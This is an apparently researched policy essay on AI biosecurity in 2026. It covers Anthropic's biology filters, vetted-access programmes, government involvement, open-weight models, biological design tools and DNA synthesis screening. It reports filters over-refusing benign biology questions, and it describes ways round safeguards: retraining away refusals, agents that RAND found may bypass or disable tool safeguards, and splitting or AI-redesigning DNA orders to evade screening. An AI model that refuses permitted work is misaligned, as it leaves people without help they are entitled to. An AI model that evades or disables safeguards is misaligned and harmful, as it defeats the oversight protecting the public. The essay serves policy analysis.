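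Other users posted blocked questions about school biology, including "Tell me about mitochondria." The complaints resumed when Fable 5 returned on 1 July, according to NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026). Unutmaz posted a screenshot of the model apparently refusing to list the top unanswered questions in cancer research. Vals AI's results suggest that such refusals were common, although the screenshots can't establish how often they happened.

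*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Dianne Na Penn, a product head at Anthropic, had acknowledged before the release that the filter would block some benign requests at first. She said the company wanted to release the model as soon as it could and was already working on improvements. Anthropic told Mint that it had been "necessary to be overly conservative" to keep malicious actors from doing highly risky research, and that it planned to offer biologists a version without these safeguards.

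The two sides agreed that the filter blocked too much but disagreed about whether an early release justified this. Anthropic could point out that a blocked user in its apps normally still got an answer, from a model that had been its best public one until that week. Blocking was more disruptive in longer work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes user reports of sessions that stopped in the middle of a task. A biologist who has to check which model produced each step of an analysis may reasonably prefer to use the weaker model throughout.

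Anthropic charges for requests that its biology classifiers block before the model has written anything, then charges separately for the Opus answer. It does not charge for requests that the hacking filter blocks at that point. The company says the charge disrupts coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and that biology was among the categories with the fewest false positives as of September 2026. It does not publish the false-positive rates. Charging attackers for every failed attempt is sensible, but researchers also have to pay when the filter blocks their questions by mistake.

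When the filter blocks a vaccine developer's question about virology, Anthropic's rules count that as a correct result, because the filter is supposed to restrict virology. Eliminating every false positive could therefore still do little to help her. For the same reason, the August update addressed complaints about mitochondria much better than complaints from professional researchers.

Unutmaz also objected that one company could decide which questions people may ask and what counts as a security issue, which he called a "nightmare scenario." A more accurate filter wouldn't address this objection, because Anthropic would still write the rules. He can use a competitor's model, which limits Anthropic's power over him, but the competitor has its own rules.

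### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind use broadly similar protections, but their public statements are less specific about what they block. OpenAI told The Irish Times that it trains its models to "safely handle dual-use biological requests" and continuously monitors for abuse. With this training, the model itself can decline a request or answer it in general terms. OpenAI also uses separate biology classifiers and bans accounts. SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra found that an early version had little protection beyond its classifiers, which shows why a company might want both classifiers and safety training.

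Dawn Bloxwich's team at Google DeepMind reviews and investigates suspicious activity across the company's models. The Irish Times reports that software across the industry blocks suspicious queries or gives a specific "safe" response instead, and that all three companies monitor account behaviour. These descriptions are too general to show which company most often blocks harmless questions or misses harmful ones.

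Account monitoring can catch patterns that a filter for single messages would miss. Ten questions may each look like ordinary research but together describe a worrying project. To look for such patterns and to find false positives, Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including that of business customers, whether they use its own service or a cloud partner's. It promises not to train models on the data and to log every time a person looks at it. A drug company that uses either model has to accept these terms for its unpublished work.

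In the five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, the company enforced its rules by blocking the accounts involved. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) described the users as scientists. Their questions would naturally sound professional, so classifiers alone might not have identified them. But blocking an account prevents only later use of that account, and a determined group can open another one. The Irish Times also cites University of Cambridge research on Boko Haram militants, who used tools from several developers, including all three of these companies, for purposes such as designing explosives. All three prohibit terrorist use, but their rules and monitoring evidently did not prevent it.

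### Where the government comes in

Federal agencies contribute to these filters in several ways without publicly writing the rules. Intelligence agencies, for example, supply information about who might attack. Anthropic justified its strict filter partly by citing the US Intelligence Community's *2026 Annual Threat Assessment*, which says that several state actors likely maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. The assessment supports the assumption that some attackers are skilled and well funded, but it doesn't help a company decide whether to allow a question about protein folding.

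Government testers, including CAISI and UK AISI in 2025, have also attacked classifiers while developers were building them. A developer may respond to a successful attack by making the filter block more. Developers' consultations with government experts are harder to trace. OpenAI told The Irish Times that it works closely with government experts, among others. Anthropic asked "a diverse range of experts" inside and outside the company about its August changes, but did not name them or say whether they included a government agency.

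The clearest public case of government pressure changing a filter is the stricter hacking classifier that Anthropic trained while Fable 5 was under export controls. Officials got this change without writing a rule, because Anthropic could not sell the model until they were satisfied. They could presumably influence a biology filter the same way. But there appears to be no public document in which a US agency sets the boundary between permitted and restricted biology questions, for Fable 5 or any other commercial model.

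Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic blocked the five users voluntarily, and argues that no legal safeguards protect against such use. If she is right, the public depends on each company staying cautious, even when a competitor's looser filter attracts its customers.

Anthropic's promises to the government after the suspension may not cover changes like the one in August, when it loosened a filter on a model that was already public. Those promises apply to new frontier models before a broad release, and to safeguards built in response to significant jailbreaks or misuse. In announcing the August change, Anthropic did not say whether CAISI or any other agency had tested the new biology classifier before users got it.

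## Who may use a model with fewer biology restrictions

If a filter keeps sending a virologist's questions to a weaker model, her only legitimate way past it is to have the developer relax it for her. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all relax their filters for some users, and each company vets those users itself. Anthropic says it developed its biology programme "in partnership with the US government". If officials helped choose the users, this would be the most direct federal role so far in deciding who gets an AI model's full help with biology.

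### How Anthropic opened its programme

In June 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5 for cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, "in collaboration with the US government". Biologists were not among the first users. Anthropic promised a broader trusted access programme soon.

On 27 August, Anthropic announced that it had enrolled the first participants in a programme for life sciences professionals, but did not say who they were or how many had joined. On 1 September, its launch post for the next models, *Made with Fable 5.1*, described the Life Sciences Verification Program as a route to Mythos 5.1. At that point, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic was "coordinating with the US government" to add more partners in the US and abroad. A few days later, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), an article from IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that advises life science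 companies on AI, called the programme an "invite-only beta".

By mid-November, researchers could apply to the programme. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites life scientists to seek access to the newest model through it, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* directs teams to it if the public model's filter blocks their legitimate work. An open application form is a real improvement on an invitation list, but the Mythos page doesn't state how many applicants are accepted. The form also doesn't establish whether foreign organisations can now join.

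### What a vetted scientist gets

Each Fable and Mythos pair is one model with two sets of safeguards, so approval changes only what the safeguards allow. Participants get safeguards that Anthropic says are designed for "professional research and development activities". All other safeguards remain in place, so a biologist who passes the vetting still can't use her access to write hacking tools.

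It is less clear how much biology the system still blocks for her. IntuitionLabs quotes a Microsoft post describing Mythos 5.1 as having "full cyber and bio capabilities", but also quotes Anthropic's guide for programmers, which says that Mythos 5.1 still runs safety classifiers covering the same categories as Fable 5. Both descriptions could be accurate if the classifiers for vetted users intervene only at a higher level of danger, but neither specifies that level. A researcher could therefore pass the vetting and still be refused an answer to the question that led her to apply.

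The benefit is clearest in protein design. Many drugs work by attaching to a target in the body, and a protein that attaches tightly can work at a lower dose. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 open-source design tools and sent the resulting designs to two outside organisations for laboratory testing. Across 12 targets, nearly half of the designs attached, compared with the 10–15% that Anthropic calls typical. On three targets, Anthropic reported that the model's designs attached ten times as strongly as the best designs submitted to competitions run by the biotechnology company Adaptyv Bio.

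One of those three targets was a surface protein of Nipah, an often fatal virus that spreads from bats to people. According to a footnote, the comparison covers only designs aimed at one part of the protein, and an outside design aimed at another part was about as strong as Claude's best. This weakens the comparison, but outside laboratories did confirm that the designs worked, which is better evidence than a quiz score.

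The relaxed safeguards seem to matter at least as much as the choice of model. In a later protein design test, Anthropic reported scores of 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 79.1% for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5, from the less expensive line, scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. Many laboratories might therefore find Opus good enough if Anthropic relaxed its filter.

Vetting makes little difference for work outside restricted biology. On a benchmark of scientific computing tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. The safeguards would hardly affect a climate scientist but might make Fable almost useless for a virologist's main work.

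### Eligibility, tiers and monitoring

Anthropic has publicly described what participants receive much more clearly than how it selects them. The programme is for life sciences professionals at "vetted organizations", but neither the launch post nor the Mythos product page lists what an applicant has to prove. IntuitionLabs notes that an organisation can't get biology access simply by paying more, and that Anthropic has described the vetting only in general terms.

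Press reports in September 2026 described two levels of authorisation. A standard authorisation would last a year before renewal, and a high-risk authorisation would cover a single project for six months. Neither of Anthropic's two pages mentions these levels or periods. The design would make sense, because yearly renewal would identify people who have changed jobs, and tying riskier access to one project would give the reviewer something specific to judge.

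Anthropic uses a lighter check to decide which scientists can get cheaper subscriptions. In August, it offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists around the world. An applicant must be a principal investigator (the head of a research group) or the equivalent at an academic or nonprofit institution, and can then add the rest of the laboratory. This check is reasonable for discounts, but it confirms only that the group's leader holds such a job. The subscriptions give biologists and chemists no model above Opus, so Anthropic evidently does not regard proof of employment as enough for access to Mythos.

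Vetted users also accept monitoring, including the 30-day data retention that Anthropic requires by default for Mythos models. A high-risk project could last 180 days, so a reviewer looking for gradual changes in a user's questions might be able to read only the last 30 days of conversations, unless the company keeps flagged ones longer.

Anthropic is replacing this arrangement for business customers with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer stores the prompts and answers in its own cloud account, automated monitoring runs on them there, and the customer is by default responsible for any human review. A drug company would keep control of its unpublished research, and its scientists would probably understand a suspicious request better than Anthropic's staff. This could work well against a single employee misusing the model, but it would work badly if the company itself were involved,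 because the company would be reviewing alerts about its own misuse.

### One researcher's route

Suppose a researcher at a small American company is developing a Nipah vaccine and uses Fable 5.2 without being authorised for fewer restrictions. The model will probably explain how the virus spreads. If she asks for help designing a protein that attaches to the virus, the filter will send her to a less capable model, because virology and molecular design are both restricted. She also can't get the discounted subscription because she works for a business.

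Her company applies to the verification programme. It would presumably have to show that it exists, develops vaccines and handles dangerous material properly. If it passes, and if the press reports are right, she gets standard authorisation for a year. Mythos can then help her choose which part of the virus the vaccine should imitate, design candidate proteins and interpret the laboratory results. When the year ends, Anthropic can check that she still works at the company and still makes vaccines.

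She then wants to know whether Nipah could mutate so that her vaccine stops working. A responsible developer would want to find out before spending years on trials, but an attacker would want the same information to defeat the vaccine. This looks like work that a high-risk authorisation is meant for, so she would describe the project and receive six months' access for that project alone. A colleague who wanted to do similar work on another virus would need his own authorisation.

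A three-year vaccine project would need at least six high-risk authorisations in a row, and a late renewal could leave a researcher with a weaker model in the middle of an analysis. A large drug company has staff for this kind of paperwork, but a researcher at a small company would probably do it herself.

Price is a smaller obstacle. Anthropic charges at least $8 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) a researcher sends to Mythos 5.2 and $40 for every million she gets back. Sending 50 million tokens and getting back 5 million would cost her at least $600, which is little compared with the cost of running a laboratory.

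### What the government did

In August, Anthropic said it was working in partnership with the government to establish the programme. In September, it said it had developed the programme with the government and had also enrolled the first participants "in partnership with the US government". Officials may therefore have had some part in admitting individual participants as well as in designing the programme.

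The word could still cover very different things. Officials might have set the criteria, for example by listing the kinds of research that need extra approval. They might have checked applicants' names against intelligence files, or read a draft and made suggestions. The difference would matter to a scientist whom Anthropic rejected. She could argue with the company if it had applied its own rules, but if an agency had objected on the basis of classified information, Anthropic might be unable to tell her why, or might not know.

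No public federal document appears to describe the government's part in the programme, so the claim rests on Anthropic's word. Some cooperation very likely took place. The administration had forced Anthropic's models offline in June and then approved the return of Mythos 5 to selected American organisations. It would probably have objected if Anthropic had falsely claimed a partnership a few weeks later. But Anthropic also benefits from the claim, which suggests to customers that officials won't cut off their access again.

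The government already vets people who work with dangerous pathogens. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, laboratories must register before they can hold certain pathogens and toxins, and the FBI checks each person who will have access. A developer could accept that clearance as part of an application, much as Dario Amodei has suggested relying on drug companies' existing controls. But the clearance would cover only some of the people who should qualify. A computational biologist who designs vaccines may never have needed it, because they may never have handled a listed pathogen. Anthropic hasn't said in its announcements whether its programme uses these federal checks.

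### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI states more of its criteria. Its help page *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a programme that gives vetted customers a less restricted version of its services. The programme is open to "select institutions" that already have a service agreement with the company. Before granting access, OpenAI considers governance and safety indicators, including the institution's biosafety and security controls. The company calls its approach conservative and acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

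This approach focuses on the institution. Anyone assessing a laboratory's safety should ask who can open its freezers and what happens after an accident, and a prompt to a chatbot can't establish either. But requiring an existing contract favours organisations that are already customers. It would exclude an independent scientist who has a good safety record but no contract before anyone looked at that record.

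OpenAI has also created GPT-Rosalind, a model for life science research, and Rosalind Biodefense, a programme open to vetted developers and to users in the US and allied governments, whereas Anthropic began with only American participants. OpenAI has named laboratories involved in this work, so outsiders can ask why it included those and not others, which they can't do with Anthropic's unnamed first participants. OpenAI has also briefed the White House on the work, but the briefings are weaker evidence of a federal role. A company can brief officials to ask for their approval or only to keep them informed, and a briefing doesn't make anyone in the White House responsible for the users the company admits.

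Google DeepMind also vets users for its trusted access programme. Because several companies make separate decisions, a scientist wrongly rejected by one can try another, but so can a malicious applicant. Developers could reduce that risk by telling each other which applicants they had rejected for security reasons, though one company's error could then shut an innocent researcher out of every leading model.

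### Why access for hackers' opponents came sooner

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is the computer security equivalent of the life sciences programme. It already offered some Opus and Sonnet models with fewer restrictions when Mythos 5.1 came out. By November, security teams could also apply for Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. Anthropic says it reviews the programme's highest tier with the US government, but it has been less specific about the federal role in biology.

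Defensive cybersecurity access has also spread more widely. Before the export controls, Anthropic announced that it was extending Project Glasswing to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries. The cyber programme also has a looser rule on data. Eligible customers who already had an agreement that Anthropic would not keep their data can stay on those terms for Mythos 5.2 until the new monitoring system is ready. Anthropic mentions no such exception for life scientists.

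There are good reasons to admit biologists more carefully than cybersecurity researchers. A security team that finds a flaw in a browser can often fix it within days and send the fix to every user. Early access gives defenders a head start, and the more of them who have it, the more flaws they can fix. When a biologist discovers how a virus might evade a vaccine, the discovery makes the world safer only if someone develops, tests and manufactures a better vaccine. That takes longer than fixing software, and in the meantime the discovery could help an attacker. This delay is a weaker reason to exclude foreign biologists, because a pathogen that escapes control will cross borders anyway.

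### The scientists Anthropic stopped

Anthropic's September misuse report bears directly on vetting, because the people whose suspected weapons-related work Anthropic stopped were reportedly scientists. The report also described attempts to use Claude for surveillance and for cyberattacks on Ukraine, according to *Biológiai kísérletekre alkalmas laboratóriumot nyitott az Anthropic, ahol az AI ötleteit tesztelhetik* (2026), an article from the Hungarian news site Qubit.

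Reuters reported that the biological finding "met some skepticism", in an article Business Standard published as *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*. Doubt is reasonable because Anthropic itself called the cases potential instances of support for biological weapons, outsiders can't inspect the conversations, and the two gain-of-function cases could have had a peaceful purpose. The company's public image also mattered a lot to it that month. Reuters noted that it was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, while Amodei was calling for slower AI development. A report of foiled weapons work could both support his argument and advertise the company's vigilance.

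The cases could still be true. Anthropic also had a reason to keep quiet, since reporting them meant admitting that state actors regularly got past its controls. A company inventing a flattering story would probably have left that out. The fairest reading is that Anthropic saw activity worth stopping but can't prove to outsiders what the users intended.

The cases support Anthropic's conclusion that a developer needs to know which institution is behind a request. But they also show why vetting is difficult. A scientist working on a state weapons programme may have a doctorate, publications and a post at a respectable institute, and would pass a check that only confirms someone is a real scientist.

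### The case for vetting and its limits

A vetting programme collects information that a classifier doesn't have, such as an applicant's employer, research history and safety arrangements. It also discourages misuse, because a named researcher who misuses the model risks her career and prosecution. If vaccine developers can get access through vetting, Anthropic can keep blocking virology for everyone else with less harm to medicine.

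Checking credentials and institutions works best against people who can't pass for scientists, such as a small extremist group. Insiders are much harder to stop. In 2010 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a vaccine researcher at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins died before he could be tried, and a National Academies review later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker would have passed any check of credentials and institution. He was also an expert, so a model might have added little to what he could do in 2001. A model that can design proteins better than most specialists might add more today.

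Screening individual users is harder for programmes that approve whole organisations. If a developer admits 200 institutions with 50 users each, 10,000 people have access, but the developer may have looked closely only at the institutions. It then depends on each employer to know its staff. Project-based authorisation helps because someone approved to study one virus would stand out when asking about another. It is less likely to catch someone whose harmful project closely resembles the approved one.

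Insiders also tend to have laboratories. In the trial with novices, most participants failed at the practical work even with a chatbot's help, but a vetted virologist has much of the skill they lacked. Automation may reduce the need for that skill. In August, Anthropic introduced a standard that lets AI agents operate microscopes, robotic arms and liquid-handling equipment, Qubit reported. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, the company's head of life sciences, told Reuters that automated laboratory work was still in its "very early innings", and a spokesperson said human oversight was essential for safety.

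Someone who steals a vetted researcher's password gets her exemptions without being vetted, and may be hard to notice because questions about dangerous viruses are normal for that account. Stricter public filters make such an account more valuable to a thief. Limiting access to approved computers or networks would make theft harder, and authorisations that expire quickly would limit how long a forgotten account stays useful. The classifiers that still apply to vetted users should also stop some of the worst requests, although a thief could get a good idea of what the system allows by reading the owner's earlier conversations.

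Vetting also keeps out honest people, and it excludes some groups more than others. Nipah outbreaks happen mostly in Bangladesh and India. Under the rules of September 2026, a laboratory there could not have used Mythos 5.1 to study the virus in its own patients, while an American company with no cases nearby could. Small laboratories everywhere face a milder version of this problem, because they may work carefully but have no compliance department to document it. A developer could admit them through a trusted partner, such as a university or public health agency that takes responsibility for their safety. That would take more effort than approving another large drug company and bring in much less money.

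Government involvement could help with some of these problems, because an agency may know that an institute is a front for a weapons programme, which a company would struggle to find out. But officials could also use decisions about access to reward friends and punish critics. The administration had already used a private list of approved customers for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the Pentagon had penalised Anthropic over an unrelated dispute. A university fighting the administration in court could reasonably wonder whether a slow response to its application was retaliation. Published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal would make favouritism easier to detect without revealing intelligence.

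Anthropic has its own interests in deciding who may use a model with fewer biology restrictions. It has set up a biology laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area and bought the biotechnology start-up Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in shares, according to Business Standard. It plans early-stage drug research in areas that traditional companies find unprofitable. Novartis's chief executive sits on its board. Qubit, citing Reuters, reported that Anthropic was not running clinical trials, partly to avoid competing with pharmaceutical customers such as Genentech, Bristol Myers Squibb and Novo Nordisk.

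Anthropic decides which biologists may use its best model, but it also does biology itself and sells to some of the largest firms in the field. No evidence has emerged that it has rejected a rival's application or sped up a customer's. But if the high-risk access tier works as the press described, a start-up working on the same disease as Anthropic would have to describe its unpublished project to a potential competitor to get that access. An outside body could review those applications instead, but it would need biological expertise and could not have contracts with the developers, and the field has few such candidates.

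## Open models, biological design tools and DNA orders

A scientist whom Anthropic turns away can download another developer's model and run it herself, and so can an attacker. Filters, vetting and account monitoring work only while a developer keeps its model on servers it controls, because every question then passes through those servers. Federal rules that cover people running downloaded models apply later, when someone orders DNA or starts an experiment.

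### Models that users run themselves

An open-weight model is a file containing the model's parameters, the numbers that training produced. Once a user has copied the file, the developer can't read her questions, screen them with a classifier, close her account or take the model back. The model still refuses the requests it was trained to refuse, but she can weaken or remove those refusals with further training. A licence may forbid weapons work, but the developer would have no way to detect a breach.

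The same freedom helps honest users. A hospital can analyse patient records without sending them to a technology company, and a virologist in Dhaka excluded from American access programmes can still use a capable model. A ban on open releases would take the models from these people too, and a government could only stop developers within its reach. China's AI industry relies more on open models, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, so an American ban would not cover many of them.

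Biological design tools are even harder to police. They are trained on genetic sequences or protein structures instead of ordinary text. A user typically enters a sequence and gets back another sequence or a score, so there is no conversation that could reveal the user's purpose. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) report in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that one index identified more than 1,100 AI-enabled biological tools released since 2019. The thresholds that Anthropic or OpenAI sets for its own models don't bind the makers of these tools. Using one well takes knowledge of both biology and programming, which until recently gave some protection against misuse.

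### Agents that operate the tools

Lee and colleagues, at RAND, tested whether AI agents could supply that knowledge, using seven leading language models, some closed and some open-weight. The agents first had to choose suitable tools for a task. Many scored at or near 80% when the question described a function, such as designing a protein. All of them did worse when they had to infer the right tool from a research scenario.

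The agents then had to run two tools, one that predicts how a virus might change to escape immunity and one that designs proteins. This meant navigating the software, recognising what information it needed and carrying out basic operations. The agents often succeeded, but most could not do it correctly every time, and their reliability varied with the protein. More biological detail in the instructions did not reliably help, so an expert might have less of an advantage over a beginner than expected.

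The tasks were simple and the study had no human participants, so it doesn't measure uplift. Its most useful result for policy is that the closed models often declined a task, or an external filter stopped them, particularly when the task involved viral proteins. A user who ran into those refusals could switch to an open-weight model.

*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, cites this test to support its concern that agents could let more people use existing biological tools. Its second concern is that agents could help experts design more dangerous threats. The brief adds that agents might rebuild a restricted tool from published papers, or restore abilities that its makers had deliberately left out. The engineer who retrained Evo 2 in a weekend did something close to the latter.

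One response is to build safeguards into the tools. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) recommends filtering the inputs and outputs of biological design tools. This could work well on a tool that its maker hosts online. But the Forum cites separate RAND research from July 2026 as evidence that AI agents may ignore, bypass or disable safeguards inside a tool. The Forum concludes that the agent, the software running it and the tool all need safeguards, along with later checks such as DNA screening. The Forum's members benefit from sharing responsibility this widely, but RAND's work gives their argument some independent support.

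### Restricting new pathogen data

Another approach is to restrict the data used to train the tools. In February 2026, more than 100 researchers endorsed a proposal in the journal Science to handle some pathogen data much as governments handle sensitive health records, Newsmax reported. Scientists with a legitimate need could still use the data, but nobody could download it anonymously. The restrictions would cover only "a narrow band of new and sensitive pathogen data", and most biological data would stay open.

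The case for restricting the data depends on how easily people can retrain a model. Some developers already leave virology data out of their tools, but Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, who co-wrote the proposal, pointed out that other people can add the data back if it is public. Restricting the data would make that harder for every model, including open ones. Restrictions would do little about data that people have already copied, so the proposal concentrates on new data.

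The open-science objection is that researchers publish data so that others can check their results and build on them. In an outbreak, even a short wait for data on a new virus could delay tests and vaccines. Scientists in poorer countries might have the most trouble getting approval, even when the data came from outbreaks among their own patients. The proposal calls on governments not to exclude such scientists, but governments would have to work out how. Pannu also acknowledged that experts have no agreed framework for deciding which datasets are dangerous, and nobody has yet written a list of datasets to restrict. The objection would be much weaker if that list were short and approvals were quick.

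### Screening DNA orders

A design on a computer can't infect anyone until somebody makes it. Laboratories commonly order custom DNA from a supplier, who can check the order regardless of which AI produced the design. According to ChinaTalk, the supplier compares the requested sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, considers whether the customer is suspicious, and then fills, delays or rejects the order.

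The US government first issued voluntary guidance on these checks in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). The Biden administration's April 2024 framework, described on ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* page, made screening a condition of federal life sciences funding. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. His AI Action Plan that July called for federally funded institutions to use suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and for this requirement to be enforced rather than left to voluntary attestation. It also proposed that suppliers share data to identify malicious customers.

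The replacement took so long that outsiders began to press for it. In June, GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) called for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Scientists, national security experts and former White House officials signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The AI companies could easily support this rule, since most of the work would fall on DNA suppliers. But major American suppliers also want a law covering the whole market, because firms that screen carefully have to compete with firms that don't.

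The White House issued the new policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months after its deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, sets out the duties, which take full effect in October 2027:

- Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers.
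- Suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with a screener that NIST has verified. They also have to confirm who each customer is, alert the authorities to suspicious orders and store their records for eight years or longer.
- Benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
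- NIST must write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences, and test screeners and suppliers by trying to get past them.

Screeners will also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose current funding and be ineligible for further funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

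Biosecurity specialists gave the policy qualified support. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting by Science. Kevin Esvelt also welcomed the policy but warned that an attacker could order many short pieces from different suppliers and join them. Writing for Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA security, Monrad and colleagues (2026) similarly report in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough on its own, because new methods can assemble genomes from short pieces.

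AI creates a second way round the checks, because it can help people redesign a dangerous sequence so that it no longer resembles the original. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* argues that fixed lists are inadequate for this reason. A stricter federal standard, due on 13 October 2026, would have required suppliers to look for sequences with dangerous functions. Less than two weeks before that date, Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance had not appeared. Upgraded screening tools help to some extent. In tests cited by the Frontier Model Forum, they detected some of the sequences that AI had reworked or that testers had split into fragments.

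The policy leaves out privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. Suppliers with both publicly and privately funded customers may decide to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy also leaves out benchtop machines already in use, although it encourages manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins. She added that people can alter existing DNA without synthesising it from scratch. For new machines, offline use will be the hardest to check. The start-up Radical Numerics claims its model can recognise natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

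An attacker could also order DNA from abroad. About 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, ChinaTalk reports. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American requirements could still spread, because foreign suppliers would have to meet them to sell in the United States. That incentive would be stronger if the rules covered every American buyer. NTI wants Congress to combine two bipartisan bills into a law with that coverage, and to require tests against AI-designed sequences. A law would also be harder for a later president to reverse.

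### The July 2026 policy on high-risk research

The government also restricts certain experiments, whether a person or an AI model suggested them. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The ban applies when work with a biological agent seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making the agent more harmful or easier to spread, helping it resist vaccines or treatments, and recreating an extinct agent.

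Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier rules centred on a limited list of pathogens, while this policy is based on the consequences of the research. This matters for AI because a newly designed organism would not be on any list.

Before applying for federal money, the lead researcher must decide whether the work fits the definition and confirm the answer in writing. The institution must certify the application, and the funding agency checks it. If the work could produce one of the seven outcomes, the researcher and an institutional committee must assess the risks and plan how to avoid them. An independent federal body then recommends whether the project should go ahead, normally within 90 days. If funded work unexpectedly fits the definition, the researcher must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. The penalties resemble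 those for DNA orders and include the loss of federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

The policy also bans funding for life sciences research in countries of concern, or by institutions or individuals of concern abroad. But it largely exempts work done only on a computer. A researcher may develop biological software or use it to design a new agent, unless an entity of concern is involved. The policy applies once she proposes to make the agent. The exemption spares much harmless modelling, but it also means the policy can't stop someone from publishing a dangerous design tool. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor this computational work.

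The line could affect the Nipah vaccine developer from the previous section if her company accepts a federal grant. She could ask Mythos to predict which mutations would defeat her vaccine, but making a virus with those mutations could count as banned research, even with Anthropic's approval.

Privately funded research mostly falls outside the policy. An institution that takes federal life sciences money must report any potentially dangerous gain-of-function work it does with other money, but the policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar oversight. No overarching federal law governs laboratory biosafety, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The Select Agent Program covers private laboratories, but only for listed agents and toxins. Trump's May 2025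 order also called for a strategy on research without federal funding by November 2025. That deadline passed, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments*, and the July policy still left the matter for a working group to explore.

The American Society for Microbiology objected that the definitions are broad, the penalties high and the distinction between dangerous and potentially dangerous work ambiguous. It warned that the ban would leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Wain-Hobson dismissed this in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, arguing that the seven categories go back to a well-known report from 2004. Even with long-established categories, a researcher still has to judge whether a risk is "substantial", and she could lose five years of funding if she gets it wrong. Cautious scientists will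 probably avoid some useful experiments as well as dangerous ones.

### RAND's layered strategy

In August, RAND (2026) proposed combining controls like these with others, arguing that no single safeguard can stop every attacker. A lone attacker might give up if they can't get materials or information. A state programme can work around such obstacles, so RAND puts more emphasis on detecting it and making an attack costly. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) summarised RAND's view of the risk as "potentially catastrophic yet manageable".

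Three of the strategy's nine measures restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools. They include managed access to sensitive systems, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already provide through their programmes. They also include safeguards for open models, but these are still easy to remove. A fourth measure would extend screening to more products and customers. The DNA policy begins to do this, and Sentinel Bio is starting a programme on contract laboratories, automated laboratories and live pathogens.

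Three more measures are meant to deter attacks through early warning, rapid response to outbreaks and attribution (working out who was responsible). Attribution has improved since the 2001 anthrax letters, but the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense does not think the country is fully ready to identify the next attacker, according to Homeland Security Newswire.

The last two measures are monitoring how people use AI models and sharing warnings between companies, agencies and governments. Developers already monitor the models they host, but the sharing of warnings is much less advanced. Suppose one developer bans an account over suspicious virology questions, and the user moves to an open-weight model and orders DNA from two suppliers. Each company might see only a minor oddity, but someone with all three records would see a pattern. Parts of a system for sharing warnings are in place, as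 Anthropic has promised the government advance copies of its threat reports and DNA screeners will report to the FBI. But Monrad and colleagues say they are still looking to develop mechanisms for passing signs of misuse to the police.

Sharing would also spread any one company's mistakes, and a loose standard for warnings would give investigators more false alarms than they could handle. RAND cautions that some measures will take years to build and that several lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone.

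### The case for preventing accidents

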